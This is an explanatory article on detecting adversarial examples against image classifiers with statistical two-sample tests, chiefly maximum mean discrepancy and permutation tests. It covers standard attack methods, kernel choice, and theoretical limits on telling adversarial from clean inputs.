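# Statistical two-sample tests for telling adversarial inputs from clean ones

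## Adversarial examples and hypothesis tests

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. Usually the input is a photograph that the classifier labelled correctly before the attacker changed the brightness of its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of data came from the same distribution. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, proposed using such tests to detect attacks. The defender compares a group of incoming images with a stock of ordinary ones and treats a difference as a sign of attack. The method often works on groups, but judging images one at a time has turned out to be much harder.

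### How attackers build adversarial examples

Call the original image x, its correct label y and the classifier f. Engineers train a classifier with a loss function L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and they lower the loss by adjusting the classifier. An attacker leaves the classifier alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

x′ = x + δ, where δ maximises L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

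The perturbation δ is the change to the image, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) showed that many earlier attacks were different ways of trying to maximise the model's loss by choosing δ within this budget. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which studies statistical detection, still starts from this maximisation.

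The bars around δ stand for a measure of its size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three common measures: the number of pixels that change (L0), the straight-line distance between the two images (L2), and the largest change to any single value (L∞). An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps.

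Raising the loss does not guarantee a wrong answer, so Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, include the outcome in their definition of an adversarial example. The classifier must label the original image correctly and the altered image incorrectly, and the altered image must lie within the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. A clean input is one that nobody has altered to fool the classifier.

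*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that such small changes suffice because their effects add up. A unit in the network may multiply each of n input values by a weight and sum the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the sum grows by about 96 times the average weight size, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum.

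Four attacks recur in detection experiments. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step, changing every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, usually from a random starting point, and after each one moves the image back inside the budget if it has left it. The Carlini–Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest change that produces the label the attacker wants. It minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′), where ℓ falls as the target label's score rises relative to the others, and c sets the balance between keeping the change small and producing the target label. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built for testing defences, runs four attacks with their settings fixed in advance: two improved versions of PGD, one search for a minimal change, and one random search that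 needs no gradients.

A detector that catches adversarial inputs from one attack may miss those from another. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the maximum amount allowed, and its inventors wanted speed more than subtlety. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) therefore advise researchers never to evaluate a detector on FGSM alone.

### Pixels and features

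A defender can compare images by their pixel values or by the values a classifier computes from them. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per label (the "logits"), and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

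The numbers in an inner layer are the features of the image, and the space they lie in is the feature space. Researchers usually use the features from the last layer before the output. These reflect an image's content more than its exact pixels, so two photographs of the same truck from different angles may have similar features even if they share hardly any pixel values.

An adversarial example has almost the same pixels as the original, but the classifier gives it a different label. Since the classifier computes the label from its last features alone, those features must have changed. This is one reason to run a statistical test on features. However, as Zhou and colleagues note, the defender needs access to the classifier's internals, which in practice limits the test to the company that runs the classifier.

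### Testing a hypothesis about a coin

Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The tester tosses it 20 times and gets 15 heads. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 tosses about 2.1% of the time, so the p-value is 0.021. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions behind the calculation are true.

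Before tossing the coin, the tester should choose a cut-off called the significance level α, which is commonly 0.05 or 0.01. If the p-value is at or below α, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. At a level of 0.05, 15 heads are enough to reject it, but 14 are not because their p-value is 0.058.

The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts this misreading first in a list of 25. The calculation that gives 0.021 assumes a fair coin, so the result cannot measure how probable that assumption is. That probability also depends on how common biased coins are. If one coin in a thousand lands heads 60% of the time and the rest are fair, then more than 99% of the coins that fail this test are fair. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*,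 a systematic review of 55 studies, found misreadings of this sort even among people with advanced statistical training.

A test can go wrong in two ways. It may reject a null hypothesis that is true (a type I error, or false alarm), or fail to reject one that is false (a type II error, or miss). The significance level caps the rate of false alarms. The power of the test is the probability that it rejects a null hypothesis that really is false, so it equals one minus the rate of misses. Here are the chances of rejecting "the coin is fair" at a level of 0.05:

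| True chance of heads | 1 toss | 20 tosses | 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (fair) | 0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| 60% | 0% | 12.6% | 62% |
| 90% | 0% | 98.9% | nearly 100% |

The top row shows the false alarm rate, which stays under 5% throughout. The other rows show power, which depends on how biased the coin is and how many times it is tossed. Navarro and Foxcroft note in their statistics textbook that statisticians design tests to keep the false alarm rate, α, small, but have no matching guarantee for misses. With twenty tosses, the test misses the 60% coin about seven times in eight, so a failure to reject may only mean that the sample was too small.

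With one toss, the test has no power. A fair coin lands heads half the time, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.5, however biased the coin is.

### Batch detectors and single-input detectors

The coin test compares data with a distribution that can be written down. That isn't possible for natural photographs, so the defender instead compares the incoming images, called the query batch, with a stored collection of clean inputs, called the reference set. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. To test it, the defender computes a number that grows as the samples differ, most often maximum mean discrepancy, a distance based on average similarities within and between the samples.

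The terms from the coin example apply here too. The significance level is the share of clean batches that the test may flag by mistake, so a defender who tests a thousand clean batches a day at a level of 0.05 should expect about fifty false alarms a day. Power is the probability of flagging a batch whose distribution does differ. It depends on the size of the batch and on the adversarial fraction η, the share of the batch that is adversarial. According to Carlini and Wagner, Grosse and colleagues considered batches in which either every image is adversarial or none is. Zhou and colleagues allow any mixture, which is closer to what a running service would receive.

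This kind of procedure is a batch detector, which gives one result for the whole batch. Zhou and colleagues imagine a company that queues recent queries and tests each window when it is full. If a window fails the test, the company can slow down the source, switch on a defence that uses more resources or send the traffic to a human inspector. None of these responses requires knowing which images were adversarial.

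A single-input detector classifies each image separately, typically by comparing a score with a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. These rates correspond to the power and false alarm rate of a batch test, but they are computed over single images instead of batches. In their review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) count only adversarial examples that fooled the classifier, so a detector gets no credit for flagging failed attempts.

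Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when most inputs are clean. If 99% of inputs are clean, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, or at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Plotting one rate against the other at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because the area averages over all thresholds, including many that are unusable in practice, a detector with a large area may still catch few attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

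### What the attacker knows

All these figures depend on who is attacking. Carlini and Wagner define three attackers by what they know of the detector:

- The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and builds adversarial examples against the classifier alone.
- The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector completely, down to its parameters, and tries to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once.
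- The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

Knowledge of the classifier is a separate matter. A zero-knowledge attacker may hold a full copy of the classifier, and in most experiments does.

An adaptive attacker knows the detector and builds inputs to evade it. The attacker solves the same maximisation as before, with an added term that rewards a low suspicion score. An attacker with limited knowledge can train a substitute detector on similar data and build images that evade it. Those images often evade the original detector too, a property called transferability. The attack success rate is the share of an attacker's inputs that the classifier mislabels in the way the attacker wanted. Against a defended classifier, it is natural to count only those that also evade the detector.

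The zero-knowledge attacker is the easiest for a detector to catch. A detector that fails against this attacker will also fail against the others, but success is only weak evidence that it would catch an attacker who has read the paper describing it.

### One image at a time

Grosse and colleagues argued that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from a classifier's training data. In the same paper they conceded that statistical tests "cannot detect adversarial examples on a per-input basis", because one example is too little to estimate a distribution from. Similarly, a single toss cannot show that a coin is biased. But an image contains thousands of numbers, so it can provide much more information than a toss. Photographs of cats and photographs of trucks also follow different distributions, and one photograph is enough to tell which it shows. Why, then, can't a defender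 pick out adversarial examples one by one if a batch of them is visibly different from a batch of clean images?

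## Maximum mean discrepancy and how the test is run

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two collections of data by considering a large class of measurements and using the one on which the collections differ most. This is useful when it is not obvious what to measure. Two collections of photographs, for example, may have the same average brightness but differ in sharpness, or match in both and differ in something that nobody thought to measure. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) develops the theory of MMD and a test based on it.

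### The largest gap in means

Let p be the distribution of clean inputs and q the distribution that the query batch comes from. A measurement is a function f that turns each input into a number. If p and q are the same, f has the same mean under both, whatever f is. MMD is the largest gap between the two means that any function in a chosen class F can produce:

MMD(p, q) = max over f in F of [E f(x) − E f(y)]

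Here x is a random draw from p, y is a random draw from q, and E stands for the mean over such draws.

Whether this number is useful depends on the choice of F. If F contained every bounded continuous function, a gap of zero would guarantee that p and q are identical, but the defender has only samples from them. For any two samples with no image in common, some continuous function equals 1 on every image in the first and 0 on every image in the second. The measured gap would then be as large for two clean batches as for a clean batch and an adversarial one.

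Gretton and colleagues therefore restrict F to smooth functions, and they define smoothness through a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian kernel k(x, y) equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. The functions in F are weighted sums of these similarity scores, f(t) = a₁k(z₁, t) + a₂k(z₂, t) + …, together with the limits of such sums. The squared norm ‖f‖² is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs, and F contains only functions whose norm is at most 1. This bound keeps the functions smooth, because f(x) and f(y) can differ by at most √(2 − 2k(x, y)), so two very similar inputs must get nearly the same value.

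### The distance between mean embeddings

A second definition of MMD avoids the search through infinitely many functions. For every valid kernel k, there is a map φ that turns inputs into vectors such that k(x, y) is the inner product ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩. For example, the kernel (1 + xy)² on ordinary numbers expands to 1 + 2xy + x²y², which is the inner product of (1, √2·x, x²) and (1, √2·y, y²). For the Gaussian kernel, the vectors have infinitely many entries, but computing k(x, y) doesn't require writing them out.

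The mean embedding of p, written μₚ, is the mean of φ(x) over draws from p. The two definitions agree for the following reason:

1. Each function f in F is itself a vector in the same space, and f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩.
2. Taking means on both sides gives E f(x) = ⟨f, μₚ⟩. The gap in means is therefore ⟨f, μₚ − μ_q⟩.
3. Since f has length at most 1, this inner product is largest when f points in the direction of μₚ − μ_q. Its value is then ‖μₚ − μ_q‖.

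So the largest gap in means equals the distance between the mean embeddings. Squaring that distance and replacing each inner product by the kernel gives a formula that contains only similarities:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y)

where x′ is a second independent draw from p and y′ a second draw from q. In words, MMD² is the average similarity within p, plus the average similarity within q, minus twice the average similarity between them.

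The third step also identifies the function that produces the largest gap, which statisticians call the witness function. Up to a constant factor it is f*(t) = E k(x, t) − E k(y, t), so it is positive where draws from p are more common than draws from q, and negative where they are rarer. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and the witness function is negative at the centre and in the tails and positive in between. The witness function can also help explain how two sets of images differ. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Sutherland, Tung and colleagues, 2016) compared real handwritten digits with digits from a generative model. The witness function indicated that the model produced slightly too many slanted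 strokes and too few upright 1s, a fault that people would struggle to notice.

### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

Some kernels cannot detect certain differences between distributions. The mean embedding for the kernel (1 + xy)² depends only on the mean of x and the mean of x², so two distributions with the same mean and variance have an MMD of zero, even if one has much heavier tails.

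A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings, so that MMD is zero only when p = q. The Gaussian kernel has this property. A test that uses it is consistent, meaning that its power against any fixed difference approaches 1 as the sample sizes grow.

The guarantee holds for unlimited data, and Gretton and colleagues show that no test can offer a similar one for a fixed sample size. In a version of their example, someone draws 10,000 images from p and defines q as a random choice among them. The distributions p and q are very different, since q can produce only those images. Yet a batch of 100 draws from q contains no repeats about 61% of the time, and such a batch is indistinguishable from 100 draws from p. Whether a test works on batches of realistic size therefore depends on how p and q differ, even if the kernel is characteristic.

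### Estimating MMD from two samples

The defender does not know p or q, so they replace the means in the formula with averages over the reference set and the query batch. There are two common ways to do this. The unbiased estimator averages k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over pairs of different reference images, adds the same average for the queries, and subtracts twice the average over all mixed pairs. The biased estimator also includes the similarity of each image to itself.

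The biased estimate of MMD² includes pairs that match each image with itself, which infl's the result because no other image is more similar to it. For two clean batches of n images and a Gaussian kernel, this estimate averages (2/n)·(1 − E k(x, x′)) instead of zero, which could be as much as 0.04 for batches of 50. The unbiased estimate omits these pairs and averages exactly MMD². It can be negative, although MMD² cannot, and it requires at least two images in each sample, so it can't be computed for a single query.

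For example, let the samples be X = {0, 1} and Y = {3, 4}, and let the kernel be k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2).

- Within X, k(0, 1) = 0.6065.
- Within Y, k(3, 4) = 0.6065.
- Between the samples, k(0, 3) = 0.0111, k(0, 4) = 0.0003, k(1, 3) = 0.1353 and k(1, 4) = 0.0111, with an average of 0.0395.

The unbiased estimate of MMD² is 0.6065 + 0.6065 − 2 × 0.0395, or about 1.13. The biased estimate is about 1.53.

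Both estimators compute the similarity of every pair of images, so their running time grows with the square of the number of images. Gretton and colleagues also give a version that uses each image only once. It is much faster but noisier, so it suits a defender with plenty of data and little computing time.

### The permutation test

An estimate of 1.13 means little until the defender knows how large MMD² gets by chance. The permutation test finds this out by shuffling the data:

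1. Choose the kernel and the significance level α.
2. Compute MMD² between the reference set and the query batch.
3. Pool all the images, shuffle them, and deal them into two new groups of the original sizes. Compute MMD² between these groups.
4. Repeat step 3 M times, and count the shuffles that gave an MMD² at least as large as the real one.
5. Compute the p-value as (1 + count) / (1 + M), and flag the batch if it is at or below α.

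Shuffling changes which group an image belongs to but not how similar any two images are, so a computer can calculate the similarities once and reuse them for every shuffle.

The procedure controls false alarms when the clean images are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that exchangeability is sufficient. Suppose all the queries are clean, and we know which images are in the pool but not which ones were queries. Every ordering of the pool is then equally likely to be the real one. Each ordering has its own MMD², and so its own p-value when compared with all the others. At most a share α of the orderings can have a p-value of α or less, because a p-value of 5% means that only 5% of the orderings have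 an MMD² at least as large. The real ordering is therefore one of these with probability at most α. This is true of every possible pool, so the overall probability of a false alarm is also at most α.

The proof does not depend on the kernel, the number of pixels, the sample sizes or the shape of the distribution. A badly chosen kernel can leave the test with little power, but the false alarm rate still stays at or below α.

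Dependence between images can make a harmless batch fail the test far too often. Successive video frames, for example, resemble one another more than they resemble the reference images, and shuffling breaks up that pattern. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replaces shuffling with the wild bootstrap, a resampling method for dependent data.

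The extra 1 in the p-value counts the real ordering, which is also one of the possible orderings. Without it, the guarantee on the false alarm rate fails. Suppose the defender uses 19 shuffles and a significance level of 1%. When every query is clean, the real MMD² is the largest of the 20 values about one time in 20. Leaving out the 1 would make the p-value zero each time this happens, so the false alarm rate would be 5% instead of 1%. With the 1, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, and a test at 1% needs at least 99 shuffles. Grosse and colleagues used 10,000 resamplings, so the correction hardly matters there.

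The threshold can also be set without shuffling. Gretton and colleagues derive one from an inequality that holds for every distribution, but because it has to allow for the worst case, the test loses much of its power. They tried it on measurements of gene activity from healthy and cancerous tissue, with 25 samples of each and 12,600 values per sample. The test with this threshold missed the difference every time, while a test that resampled the pooled data missed it 1% of the time.

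### Why four points are too few

In the example with X = {0, 1} and Y = {3, 4}, there are so few points that no random shuffling is necessary. Four points split into two pairs in only six ways:

| First group | Second group | Unbiased MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 3, 4 | 1.13 |
| 3, 4 | 0, 1 | 1.13 |
| 0, 3 | 1, 4 | −0.65 |
| 1, 4 | 0, 3 | −0.65 |
| 0, 4 | 1, 3 | −0.48 |
| 1, 3 | 0, 4 | −0.48 |

The real split and its mirror image tie for the largest value in the table, so the p-value is 2/6, or 33%. Moving Y to {300, 301} would not change the p-value, since the real split already ties for first and there are still only six splits. The biased estimator also gives 33%, because both estimators rank the splits in the same order when the two samples are the same size and each point has the same similarity to itself.

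With three points in each sample, there are 20 ways to split the pooled points, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 10%. With four in each, there are 70 splits, and the smallest p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. A test at the 5% level with equal samples therefore needs at least four points in each to be able to reject the null hypothesis.

The control of false alarms is exact in the sense that their rate never exceeds α, but the rate may be lower. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, show that if there are no accidental ties, the rate equals α only when α is a multiple of one over the number of distinct values that shuffling can produce. With four points in each sample, shuffling produces 35 distinct values of MMD², because swapping the two samples leaves the value unchanged. A test at a nominal 5% then has a true false alarm rate of 1/35, or 2.9%. The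 gap between the nominal and true rates soon becomes negligible as the samples grow, since ten points in each allow 184,756 splits.

### Choosing the kernel and its bandwidth

Once the samples are large enough for a small p-value to be possible, the power of the test depends heavily on the kernel. For a Gaussian kernel, the main choice is the bandwidth σ. If σ is tiny, every image is similar only to itself, and the unbiased MMD² is close to zero for every split. If σ is huge, all images are almost equally similar, and MMD² shrinks to roughly the squared distance between the two sample means divided by σ², so the test detects little except a difference in means.

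Many researchers set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled data. Gretton and colleagues recommend this "median heuristic" only as a compromise between the two extremes. Sutherland and colleagues tested it on two distributions, each made of 25 clusters centred on the same grid, but with the clusters of one stretched diagonally. The heuristic chose too large a bandwidth every time, because the median distance reflects the spacing of the grid, whereas the distributions differ only inside the clusters. Adversarial examples cause the same problem when the test compares pixels, because two unrelated photographs differ far more than a photograph differs from its altered copy.

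It might seem natural to choose the kernel with the largest MMD. But multiplying a kernel by ten multiplies MMD² by ten, for the real split and for every shuffle, and leaves the test exactly as it was. What counts is the size of MMD² compared with its random variation. Suppose both samples contain n images from different distributions. For large n, the unbiased estimate is approximately normal, with mean MMD² and a standard deviation of s/√n, where s depends on the kernel and the two distributions. The test flags the batch when n times the estimate exceeds a threshold c, which settles down to a constant as n grows. This gives

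power ≈ Φ( √n · MMD²/s − c/(√n · s) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The first term grows with n and the second shrinks, so for large samples the best kernel is the one that maximises MMD²/s. The formula also shows what a weak kernel costs: halving MMD²/s means that the defender needs about four times as many images to bring the first term back to where it was.

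Sutherland and colleagues proposed this criterion and tried it on the generated digits. People could tell these from real ones only 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. Sutherland's team first rounded every pixel to black or white to remove faint artefacts that would have made the task trivial. At a significance level of 1%, a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth had a power of 42%. Choosing the bandwidth by the criterion made it one fifth as large and raised the power to 57%. A kernel with a separate learned weight for every pixel detected the difference in all 100 trials.

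Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, train a neural network as part of the kernel. A Gaussian kernel treats a given distance between two inputs the same way everywhere, while a deep kernel compares features computed from the inputs, so it can be sensitive to different things in different regions. They multiply the feature comparison by an ordinary Gaussian kernel on the inputs, and mix in a small constant so that the product stays characteristic even if the training goes badly. Over four test problems, the deep kernel had an average power of 76% when they trained it to maximise MMD²/s, 65% when they maximised MMD alone, and 60% when they trained the network as a classifier. Gao and colleagues later built a kernel for adversarial examples from the features of the classifier under attack.

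If the defender picks the kernel that best separates two samples and then tests the same samples, the real split has an unfair advantage over the shuffled ones. The defender must either train a new kernel for every shuffle, which is slow, or train on one part of the data and test on the rest. Sutherland et al. and Liu et al. both take the second approach.

### Related tests

The energy distance compares distributions through distances instead of similarities:

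2E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

Grosse and colleagues measured the energy distance alongside MMD and described it as the special case in which "one does not apply any kernel". That wording is loose, because the energy distance corresponds to the kernel k(x, y) = ½(‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖). With this kernel, the ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ terms in MMD² cancel, leaving exactly half the energy distance. The energy distance has no bandwidth to set, which is convenient but leaves the defender nothing to adjust when the test lacks power.

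Another approach is to train a new classifier on part of the data to tell the two samples apart, then measure its accuracy on the rest. If the samples come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to 50%. Accuracy only slightly above 50% can still be strong evidence of a difference. With 1,000 held-out images, half from each sample, guessing would reach 55% less than one time in 1,000.

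Liu and colleagues show that this classifier two-sample test is an MMD test in disguise. Let g(x) be the score that the new classifier gives to x, with a positive score meaning "first sample". Take a kernel that equals ¼ if both inputs have positive scores and 0 otherwise. The mean embedding of a distribution is then half the probability of a positive score, and MMD works out as the difference between the accuracy and 50%. This kernel throws away information, since a score just above zero counts as much as a very confident one. A variant compares the mean scores of the two samples instead. Liu and colleagues compared the power of these tests at a significance level of 5%, using real and generated digits, and also CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, against CIFAR-10.1, a later collection that was meant to match it:

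| Test | Digits, 200 per sample | Digits, 400 per sample | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, Gaussian kernel with optimised bandwidth | 18.8% | 36.3% | 31.6% |
| Classifier test, accuracy | 19.3% | 64.6% | 45.2% |
| Classifier test, mean score | 23.4% | 70.6% | 52.9% |
| MMD, deep kernel | 55.5% | 99.6% | 74.4% |

A defender who cannot spare data for training may prefer to try several kernels at once. Running ten separate tests at 5% each could raise the chance of at least one false alarm to 50%. But the permutation argument works for any statistic, including one that combines several kernels, as long as the defender recomputes the whole combination after every shuffle. MMDAgg runs a test for each kernel and flags the batch if any of them rejects, with stricter individual thresholds that keep the overall false alarm rate at or below α. MMD-FUSE merges the MMD values, each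 scaled by its typical size, into a single number close to their maximum. Zhou and colleagues go beyond MMD with a statistic that combines a comparison of how widely the features spread with a comparison of how much they change under random noise.

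## In what sense adversarial and clean inputs have different distributions

A two-sample test can tell adversarial inputs from clean ones only if their distributions differ. It isn't obvious that they do, because adversarial examples look like ordinary photographs. Grosse and colleagues argued that the distributions must differ, because otherwise the classifier would label adversarial examples correctly. The argument has gaps, but a repaired version proves that the difference is very large. A defender may still be unable to measure it.

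### The argument from misclassification

The argument applies to one class of images at a time, for example trucks:

1. The class has a real distribution, which both the training images and the clean test images come from.
2. The classifier sees only a limited number of training images, so it learns an approximation of the real distribution.
3. An adversarial example made from a picture of a truck is still a picture of a truck, so the distribution of adversarial trucks is consistent with the real one.
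4. The distribution of adversarial trucks differs from the learned approximation. If the two were the same, the classifier would label the adversarial trucks correctly.
5. With enough data, a consistent test detects any difference between two distributions, so it can detect adversarial examples.

The first premise is the usual assumption in machine learning, and it holds when researchers split one collection of images at random into training and test sets. The second is true in the sense that classifiers trained on limited data make mistakes. But most image classifiers have a "learned distribution" only figuratively, because they estimate how probable each label is for a given image and don't estimate how common the image itself is.

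This causes a problem in the last step. The defender compares the queries with a reference set of photographs from the real distribution, but the argument shows only that adversarial examples differ from the learned distribution. If "consistent with" in the third premise meant "the same as", adversarial trucks would follow the real distribution exactly and the test could never detect them. But images can all belong to a class without following the distribution of that class. Photographs of trucks at night, for example, are distributed differently from truck photographs in general.

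The fourth premise is also too strong. Classifiers mislabel some clean images, even though these come from the same distribution as the training data. If adversarial examples followed the clean distribution, the classifier would mislabel them at the same rate as clean images. Replacing the fourth premise with this claim repairs the argument.

### A lower bound on the difference

Let p be the distribution of clean images and q the distribution of successful adversarial examples. Let E be the set of images the classifier gets wrong. Suppose that 5% of clean images fall in E, so p(E) = 0.05. Every successful adversarial example falls in E by definition, so q(E) = 1.

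The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(p, q) = max over events A of |p(A) − q(A)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same image. Since E is one of the events in the maximum,

TV(p, q) ≥ q(E) − p(E) = 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

A proof in *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (2024) also merges all the outcomes inside an event into one and all the outcomes outside it into another, which turns each distribution into a biased coin. Here the two coins come up "wrong" 5% and 100% of the time.

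The lower bound on the distance rises with the classifier's accuracy. Carlini and Wagner attacked one network that classified 99.4% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly and another that classified 91.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. If an attack always succeeds, the distance is at least 0.994 for the first network and 0.915 for the second. The distance is smaller when a batch mixes clean and adversarial inputs. If a share η of the queries is adversarial, the queries follow the distribution (1 − η)p + ηq, whose distance from p is η times the distance between q and p. With one adversarial example in ten queries, a guaranteed distance of 0.95 falls to 0.095.

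The derivation assumes that each image has one true label and that the perturbation leaves this label unchanged. Without the second assumption, an attacker could replace each digit with a random clean image of another digit. The classifier would then almost never output the original label. But if all ten digits are equally common and the attacker picks evenly among the other nine, the replacements follow the clean distribution exactly, so the total variation distance is zero.

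A small perturbation budget is meant to keep the perturbation from changing an image's correct label, and for most photographs it does. Changing each pixel by a few brightness levels will not turn a photograph of a truck into one of a cat. But for an ambiguous image, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, a slight change could alter the correct label, or there may be no single correct label. If the classifier's answer were correct for 10% of the supposed adversarial examples, the bound would fall from 0.95 to 0.85.

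A collection of unaltered photographs that the classifier mislabels is as far from the clean data as the bound requires adversarial examples to be. Images in E are 20 times as common in this collection as in the clean distribution, and all other images are absent, so the total variation distance is exactly 0.95. The bound therefore does not show that tampering leaves a trace in the pixels.

### Why the defender cannot use the separating event

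If the defender could check whether an image was in E, they could flag every image that the classifier gets wrong. This would catch all successful adversarial examples, with a false positive rate of 5%.

A batch test would be nearly as simple. It is the coin test again and needs no kernel. A person labels 20 queries by hand and counts the classifier's mistakes. With clean images, four or more mistakes occur only 1.6% of the time, so four are enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. If a fifth of the incoming queries are adversarial, each query has a 24% chance of being a mistake, and the test flags the batch about 74% of the time.

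But the person had to supply the correct labels. The defender knows the classifier's outputs but not the correct labels. A program that reliably detected the classifier's errors would have to use information about the image that the classifier had missed, which makes detection almost as hard as classifying the images correctly. In practice, the defender has to measure something else and hope that it also differs between adversarial and clean inputs.

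### How a large difference can disappear

Imagine an attack on a digit classifier that makes every 0 read as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with every 9 read as a 0. All ten digits are equally common, and the classifier mislabels 5% of clean digits, with its mistakes spread evenly over the wrong answers. The distance between clean and adversarial inputs then depends on what the defender measures:

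| Measurement | Clean inputs | Adversarial inputs | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted digit | Each digit 10% | Each digit 10% | 0 |
| True digit | Each digit 10% | Each digit 10% | 0 |
| Both together | They match 95% of the time | They never match | 0.994 |

Neither the predicted digit nor the true digit differs between the two kinds of input. Together they separate the inputs almost perfectly.

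Taking a measurement of an image cannot increase the total variation distance. Let g be any fixed function of an image, such as its average brightness or its features in some layer of a network. An event about g(x), for example "the brightness is above one half", is also an event about x. A defender who sees only g(x) therefore has a subset of the original events to use, and the maximum difference in probability over a subset cannot be larger than the maximum over the full set. This result is called the data processing inequality. *A numbers-on-foreheads game* (2015) includes a version for functions with a random component, so adding noise to the images before measuring them cannot increase the distance either.

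The inequality gives no lower limit, because a function that returns the same number for every image reduces the distance to zero. So the distributions of clean and adversarial images can be 0.95 apart even if a particular feature has the same distribution in both.

An attack need not change the distribution of features, even those from the classifier's last layer. It has to change each image's features, but a two-sample test compares one collection of images with another, not each image with its original. If an attack gave every truck the features of a typical cat and every cat the features of a typical truck, the collection of features could stay the same.

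Gao and colleagues asked whether adversarial and clean data really had different distributions, since MMD with a Gaussian kernel on pixels had failed to distinguish them. They plotted the last-layer features of CIFAR-10 images in two dimensions. The clean images showed a clear structure by class, which the adversarial examples had lost. They concluded that the distributions did differ and that the earlier test had been too weak to detect the difference.

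### A positive MMD can still be tiny

With a characteristic kernel, the MMD between clean and adversarial images must be greater than zero, but it can be too small to detect with a batch of realistic size.

Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, proved an inequality that implies MMD ≤ 2·TV for a Gaussian kernel. A large MMD therefore requires a large total variation distance (TV), but the total variation distance can be large when the MMD is small. They illustrated this by multiplying a smooth density by 1 + ½ sin(νπx), which adds ripples that become finer as ν grows. The total variation distance between the smooth and rippled densities stays at about 0.16 however fine the ripples are, but the MMD shrinks towards zero because the kernel averages over nearby points, so neighbouring peaks and troughs cancel.

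*Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces* (Steinwart and Ziegel, 2017) shows that for any characteristic kernel, if the space of inputs is rich enough, some pairs of distributions have the maximum total variation distance and an arbitrarily small MMD. For example, suppose we randomly divide two million different clean images into two halves. Drawing uniformly from each half gives two distributions with no images in common, so their total variation distance is 1. But because each half is a large random sample of the same clean distribution, the squared MMD between them with a Gaussian kernel averages at most 2/1,000,000.

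The theorem assumes infinitely many possible inputs, so it does not strictly apply to digital images, which are finite in number. This gives a defender little practical help, because there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

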